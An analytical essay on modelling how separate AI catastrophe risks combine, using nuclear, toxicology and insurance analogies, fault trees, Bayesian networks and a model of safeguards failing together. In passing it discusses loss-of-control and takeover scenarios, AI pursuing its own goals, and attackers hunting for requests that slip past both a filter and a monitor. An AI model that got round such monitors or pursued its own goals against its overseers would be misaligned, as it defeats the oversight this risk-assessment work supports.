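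Something similar had happened at Oconee, an American plant where three reactors shared a turbine building. In 1976 several million litres of water flooded the building, and only luck prevented the loss of pumps that all three reactors needed. The operator made changes, but a 1983 flood study found that the risk of core damage was still above 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Further changes brought it below 1 in 10,000. Fukushima Daiichi also had a warning in 1991, when a leaking seawater pipe flooded a room and disabled an emergency generator. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), seems to have dealt with such leaks but not with water from outside.

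A thorough assessment of one hazard can therefore expose a weakness that also matters for another. An AI company that properly tested its monitoring for cyber misuse might find a fault that would also affect its monitoring for biological misuse. This works only if the two hazards share the weak point, as the burst pipe and the tsunami did. Assessing one hazard thoroughly would not have revealed the competition for staff or the hydrogen flowing between buildings.

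The IAEA is probably too confident that another study would have changed what TEPCO did. The company already had an estimate that a tsunami had about a 1 in 100 chance each year of exceeding the design height. The review puts the frequency of a tsunami as severe as the one in 2011 at about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 4% over 40 years. TEPCO didn't act in time on a troubling estimate for a single hazard, and assessing the risks in a different order wouldn't correct that.

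### What changed in nuclear guidance

After the accident, the IAEA changed its safety requirements. Assessments of sites with several facilities must now cover events that affect more than one facility at once, and the dangers each facility poses to the others. Sites must have enough qualified people to manage emergencies at all their facilities at the same time. Each reactor needs its own safety systems, but designers should also consider allowing connections between reactors, since a working reactor may be able to support one that is failing.

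The IAEA's method for assessing several reactors on a site still begins with separate studies, and the agency assumes that the operator has completed one for each distinct type of reactor there. Engineers review those studies, pick out events that could affect several reactors, and build the combined model from them. In addition to the older measure, the frequency of core damage per reactor-year, they need to measure the frequency of accidents per site-year and distinguish accidents that damage one core from those that damage several.

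Even a correct count of accidents can miss part of the harm. Radiation causes immediate illness only above a certain dose. Suppose, with invented figures, that this threshold is 100 units and an accident at either of two reactors would expose a nearby resident to 60. As with the eight chemicals, each exposure is below the threshold but the total is above it, so she would become ill immediately only if both accidents happened together.

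Specialists who met at the IAEA in 2019 reported that accidents involving several reactors could make up a large part of the risk, depending on the site. Outside hazards such as earthquakes dominated the shared risk when reactors of similar design shared little equipment. If they did share equipment, its failure could account for much of the shared risk. Accidents involving several reactors could contribute much less at sites where outside hazards were weak. The IAEA accepts that a rough, deliberately pessimistic estimate may be enough if it meets the site's safety goal.

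The history supports the worry that a second stage may never arrive. Engineers completed a study of several reactors at Seabrook, an American plant, in 1983. Specialists knew about the issue for decades, but according to the IAEA, it became prominent only because of the 2011 accident. The agency began its new work in 2012 and published the detailed method in 2023. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes a European project on wider assessments that ran from 2013 to 2016, needed more than 100 experts and produced 24 technical reports. Researchers were still developing methods for combined hazards in 2025, when *Development of a Probabilistic Risk Assessment Method for Combined Hazards*, by Choi, Nishida and colleagues, presented a general framework.

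A reactor may run for 40 years with mostly the same pipes and buildings, so a map of its connections stays useful while engineers improve the method. An AI developer that took 11 years would be assessing models that nobody used any more. AI developers also have to consider attackers who may look for a system's weakest point, a danger that reactor designers can leave out when they study natural hazards.

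### Evidence that AI assessors lack

Toxicologists could find out which rule worked because yeast tests are quick to repeat. They predicted the effect of a mixture, measured it, and rejected the rules whose predictions failed. AI assessors can do the same when a test can include everything that matters, as when AISI measured a model's skill and conduct in the same simulated attack. But they can't stage an outbreak during a cyberattack to measure how many more people would die.

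Banks can't run that kind of experiment on an economy either, but they have records. Breuer and colleagues fitted their model to quarterly figures from 1980 to 2005, about 100 observations of how growth, interest rates and exchange rates move together. But the worst outcomes in their simulation were far rarer than anything in those 25 years of data. For the riskier borrowers, the estimate for the worst 0.1% of outcomes had a standard error of about 9% from random variation in the simulation, not counting uncertainty about the model itself. AI assessors have no comparable record of catastrophic losses, and records from one generation of models may be a poor guide to the next.

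Nuclear engineers are in the position most like that of AI assessors, because serious accidents are rare and the IAEA finds little data on equipment that fails at several reactors at once. They partly compensate by testing parts and studying near misses. AI assessors could learn from the break-in at Hugging Face in the same way, provided they ask what else might have gone wrong. TEPCO learned little from the 1991 leak because it repaired only the fault it had just seen.

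An AI assessor who can't test which rule is right can still report the results of more than one. In the invented chemical example, the same eight measurements gave 8% under one rule and 39% under another. If the acceptable limit were 50%, the choice of rule would not affect the decision. If it were 20%, the developer would need a reason to believe the lower figure, and measuring each chemical alone more precisely would not provide one.

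## How combined probability and harm are modelled

An AI assessor who can't test a combination of channels directly has to model it. She removes duplicate entries for events that appear under more than one channel, screens pairs of channels for interaction, diagrams the causes and steps the channels share, and estimates how likely each event is given the others. She then calculates the joint harm and tests how much the result depends on each input.

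A recent survey of experts shows that separate estimates for each risk channel can leave the combined estimate almost completely undetermined, so modelling how the channels interact can change the result substantially.

### What five separate probabilities leave open

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The survey, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, ran in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy, within five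 years.

These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts rated most severe:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The ranking uses average severity, so these five risks aren't quite the five most likely catastrophes. AI that pursues its own goals, at about 17%, comes well above false information.

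The figures in the middle column apply if companies and governments carry on as they are, and those in the right-hand column apply if companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Neither scenario rules out the other risks, so it is natural to read the figures as marginal probabilities.

The chance of at least one of these catastrophes without new safeguards depends on how much they overlap, which the survey's estimates don't determine. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe in 215, weapons and cyberattacks in 210, and so on down to 128 for false information. If the catastrophes overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 215 futures, and the chance of at least one is 21.5%. If they never overlap, they occur in 215 + 210 + 180 + 166 + 128 = 899 futures, and the chance is 89.9%. If they are independent, it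 is 63%.

The chance of several catastrophes occurring together is just as uncertain. The 210 futures with a weapons or cyber catastrophe could all lie within the 215, or none of them could, so the chance of both is anywhere from 0 to 21%. Assuming independence gives 4.5%. For all five together, the range is 0 to 12.8%, and assuming independence gives about 0.02%. An assessor who assumes independence because she has no information about dependence chooses a figure very close to the bottom of that range.

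Surveying more experts wouldn't help much. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities is about 10 points wide (16.9% to 26.4%), but the range for at least one catastrophe is 68 points wide even if all five averages are exactly right.

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about that probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the correlations are mostly positive, the chance of at least one catastrophe probably lies between 21.5% and 63%. This narrower range is useful, and it requires only a judgement about whether the correlations are mostly positive or negative. Attackers who switch routes when one is blocked would make the correlations more negative, which would raise the chance.

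The estimate also depends on which safeguards are assumed. With pragmatic safeguards, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 12% and roughly 50%. Comparisons between safeguard assumptions are loose, because the survey described the safeguards only briefly and experts may have imagined different policies.

### Removing overlaps

Some of the overlap may come from counting one event under several headings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a developer had released the system too early to beat a rival, an attack with that weapon could also count under competitive dynamics. Assessors have to remove this double counting before they model any interaction.

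One solution is to assign each catastrophe to a single category. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 contest essay, divides catastrophes related to artificial general intelligence (AGI) into loss of control and everything else. AGI means AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work.

The essay derives its total from forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site. These gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives 17%. The essay divides that by 65%, its figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then. The division assumes that AI causes no such catastrophe if AGI arrives after 2070 or never.

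They then split the 26% using four questions: whether competition is intense or mild, whether AI capabilities take off quickly or slowly, whether one system dominates or several do, and whether the systems are aligned with human goals. This gives 16 branches. They assign 9.6% of all the catastrophes (60% × 50% × 40% × 80%) to the branch with intense competition, a fast takeoff, several systems and misaligned AI. For each branch, they estimate how many of the catastrophes involve loss of control and how many are unrecoverable.

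| | Loss of control | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

These figures can be added (apart from rounding) because each catastrophe is counted only once. Mixed cases make them harder to compare. If a misaligned AI damages public reasoning and this leads to nuclear war, the essay counts the war under loss of control. The essay uses the closeness of 5.7% and 6.0% to argue that Open Philanthropy, the funder that sponsored the contest, should pay more attention to dangers such as AI-worsened nuclear war. But if one percentage point of the 5.7% consisted of mixed cases, moving them to the other column would give 4.7% and 7.0%. The comparison therefore depends partly on how mixed cases are classified. So does the apparent benefit of measures against nuclear war, because they might prevent catastrophes in both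 columns.

The total is also fixed in advance, so raising the share for loss of control lowers the share for everything else. The writers accept that this needn't reflect a real fall in the other risks. They also give single figures without ranges and advise others to test their claims.

An assessor can avoid having to assign an event to a single channel by recording it once and labelling it with every channel involved. If 3% of futures contain a purely cyber catastrophe, 2% a purely biological one, and 1% a single catastrophe that involves both, the total is 6%. The assessor can still see that cyber safeguards might affect up to 4 percentage points of that total.

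### Fault trees and event trees

Five risks form ten pairs. The survey's probabilities alone do not rule out any pair, because the two catastrophes in each could coincide with a probability of 12.8% or more. The assessor therefore has to screen the pairs by mechanism, and can then draw those that remain.

Suppose an analyst is worried about two events in the next decade: a cyberattack that disables a country's hospitals and a biological attack that becomes a catastrophe. In the simplest case, both attacks require an AI model stolen from its developer. Using invented figures, say the chance of theft is 10%. If a theft occurs, the chance of the cyberattack is 50% and the chance of the biological catastrophe is 10%, so their overall probabilities are 5% and 1%.

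A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome and works backwards to its causes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the tree connects these causes through logic gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

Here the top outcome is that both attacks happen, so an AND gate joins them. Below each attack, another AND gate joins the theft to that attacker's success. Multiplying the two attacks' probabilities, 5% and 1%, gives 0.05%, but this counts the theft's 10% chance twice because the theft appears in both branches. The theft has to happen only once, so the correct figure is 10% × 50% × 10%, or 0.5%, which is ten times as high.

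Engineers also use the tree to find its minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that produce the outcome. This tree has only one, and it includes the theft, so preventing the theft would prevent the double disaster. If the attackers had a second source for the model, the tree would need an OR gate for the two sources, and preventing the theft would not be enough.

An event tree works forwards from a single starting event. The assessor begins with the theft, asks whether the cyberattack happens, and then asks whether the biological catastrophe does. At each branch, she can use a probability that depends on what has already happened. Suppose the chance of a biological catastrophe is 15% if the hospitals are down and 5% if they are working:

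| Outcome after the theft | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% × 50% × 15% | 0.75% |
| Cyberattack only | 10% × 50% × 85% | 4.25% |
| Biological catastrophe only | 10% × 50% × 5% | 0.25% |
| Neither | 10% × 50% × 95% | 4.75% |

The separate probabilities are still 5% and 1%, but the chance of both is now 15 times their product. The fault tree included the shared cause, and the event tree added the effect of the first harm on the response to the second. However, the assessor had to choose which attack came first. If the biological attack might come first and leave hospitals more exposed to a cyberattack, she needs another event tree.

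Koessler and Schuett note that Barrett and Baum had already used both kinds of tree to study a takeover by a superintelligent AI, but suspect that such trees are too simple on their own to explain catastrophic AI risks, which involve political and economic events as well as failing components. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system might fail in a way that nobody included in the tree. This seems right, but it is a better reason to treat a tree's answer as incomplete than to do without one, since the tree still corrected a tenfold error in a simple case.

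### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent several causes and effects at once. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), its nodes represent events or states and its arcs represent conditional dependencies between them. In the example, arcs run from theft to both the hospital attack and the biological catastrophe, and another runs from the hospital attack to the biological catastrophe.

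The assessor can now also allow for attacks that don't need the stolen model. She keeps the 10% chance of theft and the 50% chance of a hospital attack after one, and adds a 10% chance of a hospital attack without a theft. For the biological catastrophe she needs four figures:

| Model stolen? | Hospitals disabled? | Chance of biological catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
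| No | Yes | 3% |
| No | No | 1% |

Working through the combinations gives a 14% chance of a hospital attack, a 2.1% chance of a biological catastrophe, and a 1.02% chance of both. Multiplying the first two probabilities would give only 0.29%.

The network can also be used to update probabilities after an event. If attackers disable the hospitals, the chance that someone has stolen the model rises from 10% to 36%, and the chance of a biological catastrophe rises from 2.1% to 7.3%. If a faulty software update disables the same hospitals instead, the chance of a biological catastrophe rises only to 4.2%. The hospitals are equally short of working equipment in both cases, but the second increase is smaller because a faulty update isn't evidence of a theft.

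This difference matters when the assessor compares safeguards. Making hospitals immune to cyberattack would cut the chance of a biological catastrophe from 2.1% to 1.4%. Preventing the theft would cut that chance to 1.2% and also lower the chance of a hospital attack from 14% to 10%. Jackson and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the mathematics for predicting the effects of such interventions, as opposed to observing that an event has occurred.

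Small networks are easy to fill in, but the number of probabilities needed grows quickly as events have more possible causes. This network needs seven in total, while a single event with six possible causes, each present or absent, needs 64. Jackson and colleagues list the computing required and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts as limits of the method.

The assessor can at least check the experts' estimates against one another. Suppose a cyber specialist says that 7.3% of hospital attacks would coincide with a biological catastrophe, and a biologist says that 10% of biological catastrophes would coincide with a hospital attack. With the separate probabilities above, the first answer implies that the chance of both is about 1%, and the second implies about 0.2%. At least one figure must be wrong. The two specialists can then discuss the discrepancy, though the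 check doesn't show which figure is wrong.

### Safeguards that fail together

Sometimes the assessor suspects that two safeguards share weaknesses but can't list them. Engineers often deal with this problem in backup equipment by using the beta-factor model, which replaces the list with one number. If each safeguard has a probability p of failing, and a share b of those failures would disable both, the chance that both fail is approximately:

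P = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term is a shared failure. The second is the chance that the two safeguards happen to fail separately.

Suppose a filter and a monitoring system each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If 10% of each system's failures are shared, the shared failures contribute 0.1% and coinciding independent failures add 0.0081%, for a total of about 0.108%. Joint failure is then almost 11 times as likely as it would be under independence, and shared failures account for more than 90% of it.

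Adding a third safeguard with the same shared weakness would reduce the chance of joint failure only from 0.108% to about 0.100%. If the safeguards failed independently, adding a third would reduce that chance a hundredfold. Keeping two safeguards but cutting the shared portion from 10% to 5% would reduce it to 0.059%. A developer might therefore gain more from building its monitoring on a different model than from adding another filter based on the same one.

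The value of b is hard to choose. Engineers can study records of accidental equipment failures, but an attacker may deliberately keep trying until he finds a request that gets past both the filter and the monitor. If half of all failures were shared, both safeguards would fail together 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often as if they failed independently. Tests of each safeguard alone could measure p very accurately but wouldn't show how often both fail together, so the developer would need to run the same attacks against both.

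### Adding up the harm

Expected losses can be added even when the events are dependent. Suppose each of two disasters has a 10% chance of happening and costs $100 billion. In 100 equally likely futures, each happens in ten, so together they cost $2,000 billion, an average of $20 billion per future. Both disasters occur in one future if they are independent and in ten if they always coincide, but the total cost is the same.

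The Bayesian network shows how much it matters that each estimate accounts for the other channel. Suppose a hospital attack costs $100 billion, and a biological catastrophe costs $1,000 billion if hospitals are working and $1,500 billion if they aren't.

| Outcome | Probability | Total loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack only | 12.98% | $100 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Biological catastrophe only | 1.06% | $1,000 billion | $10.6 billion |
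| Both | 1.02% | $1,600 billion | $16.3 billion |

The expected loss is $39.9 billion. A biology team that assumed the hospitals would keep working would use the 1.4% probability and the lower cost, and report $14 billion. The cyber team would also report $14 billion. The two reports total $28 billion, about $12 billion less than the expected loss. Roughly $7 billion of the gap arises because disabled hospitals make a biological catastrophe more likely, and roughly $5 billion because they make it more expensive.

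Both disasters occur in only about 7% of the futures in which at least one occurs, but that 7% accounts for 41% of the expected loss. An insurer or a government therefore needs the probability of each possible combined loss as well as the expected loss.

The MIT-led survey doesn't give losses precise enough to combine with probabilities. Its catastrophic level covers financial losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so two catastrophes with the same probability could differ a hundredfold in cost.

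Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest getting the missing figures from insurance underwriters. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and a team of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Decision-makers would then summarise the results, and the teams would repeat the process. The proposal is based on an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks unlike any that have happened. The two teams would work independently, presumably so that the people who invent a vivid scenario don't also decide how probable it is.

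They begin with a standard insurance formula, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes occur on average once every 50 years and cost an average of $500 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion a year.

In this basic form, catastrophes arrive at a constant rate, and the size of each loss doesn't depend on the others, so one disaster doesn't make the next more likely or worse. The model therefore omits most of what an assessor of interactions wants to know. Carpenter and colleagues then present a more general model and note that far more complicated ones are possible. An assessor could also treat a linked cyberattack and outbreak as one event with a single large loss. That would fit their requirement that events be disjoint, meaning that no two scenarios describe the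 same occurrence, but someone would first have to identify the link.

### Testing which inputs matter

Every figure in the network was invented, so the assessor needs to know which ones affect the answer most. If the chance of theft were 2% instead of 10%, the chance of both disasters would fall from 1.02% to 0.44%. If it were 30%, the chance of both would rise to 2.5%. The chance of a biological catastrophe when the hospitals are down but nobody has stolen the model matters less. Varying it from 1% to 6% moves the result only from 0.84% to 1.29%. The assessor's next week is therefore better spent working on the theft estimate with the security team than refining this figure.

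She should test the arrows as well as the numbers. If the state of the hospitals makes no difference to an outbreak, the last arrow disappears and the chance of both falls to 0.34%. If theft is also only 2% likely, the chance of both falls to 0.15%. That is lower than either change produces alone, so she would miss it if she changed one assumption at a time.

Murray and colleagues automate much of this work. Their experts give a most likely value and a range for each input. A computer then draws thousands of values from those ranges and combines them, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a spread of possible risks instead of one number.

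Ignoring shared uncertainty can distort such a simulation. Suppose two steps of an attack each have either a 10% or a 40% chance of success, and the assessor thinks the two values equally likely. If she draws the values independently, the average chance that both steps succeed is 6.25%. But if both values depend on how capable the next AI model will be, they will probably be high together or low together. If they always match, the average is 8.5%, halfway between 1% and 16%. The simulation therefore needs to use the same draw of the model's capability for both steps, even if the steps would be independent once that capability was known.

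### What the AI papers have tested

Without a record of AI catastrophes, nobody can compare these models' main predictions with outcomes, so the papers offer other kinds of evidence for their methods.

Murray and colleagues describe their method as validated through extensive application to cyber risks. This shows that a team can carry it out from start to finish, but not that its estimates are accurate. They acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to check risk models properly. As a partial check, they mention that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common such attacks can be. For example, if an event had a 14% chance of happening each year, there would be only about a 5% chance of 20 years without one. The check rules out very high estimates for the past, but a new AI model could change the rate.

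Their method also makes predictions that could prove wrong. If the modellers predicted a tenfold increase in cyber damage and yearly losses barely changed, they would know something was wrong. They don't claim the method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption, so it is better suited to a stolen model than to the gradual weakening of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes.

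The wide probability bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use imply less false precision than decimals, but they don't show how the events depend on each other. If two events each have a probability between 1% and 10% and are independent, the chance of both is between 0.01% and 1%. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

Carpenter and colleagues derive their claimed advantage over relying on past losses mathematically, from assumptions about the cost of writing and evaluating scenarios. Their result can't show whether underwriters, who normally learn from past claims, would estimate AI losses well.

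Sienicki and Sienicki insist on a separate argument for every step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe, since evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path. They give no probabilities to validate. They also reject a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because some disasters don't need all three. For example, a person could do great harm with an AI system that has little autonomy, but the formula would put that risk near zero.

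Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, still list validation among the field's open questions. They also find no agreement on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling, although the EU Code requires developers to use it. They judge that current methods can't handle the number of variables and changing interactions in AI risk. A developer that models two or three plausible links can therefore claim to have done useful work, but not to have measured its total risk.

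### The objection about false precision

A sceptic could say that this modelling makes the assessment worse. The assessor doesn't know the chance of a biological catastrophe after a theft and a hospital attack, so she writes down 15%, multiplies it by other estimates, and reports 1.02%. A reader may take the decimals as a sign of knowledge. More inputs also give a developer more places to choose a convenient number.

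The second point is serious, and publishing every input with its reasons only partly answers it. But an assessor who leaves out the conditional probabilities and multiplies 14% by 2.1% has still invented one, because she has assumed that a biological catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a hospital attack occurs. She has less reason to believe this than the figures in the network, since she already knows of a theft that could lead to both. An assessor with no view on the dependence can report the bounds, which require no invented figure. Here, the chance of both is between 0 and 2.1%.

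Whether the network's estimate of 1.02% is falsely precise depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer's limit for the double disaster is 1%, the estimate exceeds it by far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, and it would be silly to stop a release because of the last two digits. It is more useful to report that the decision depends heavily on how likely a theft is, which the security team can investigate. If the limit is 0.1%, every version tested above exceeds it, with estimates from 0.15% to 2.5%, so the developer can act without knowing which is right.
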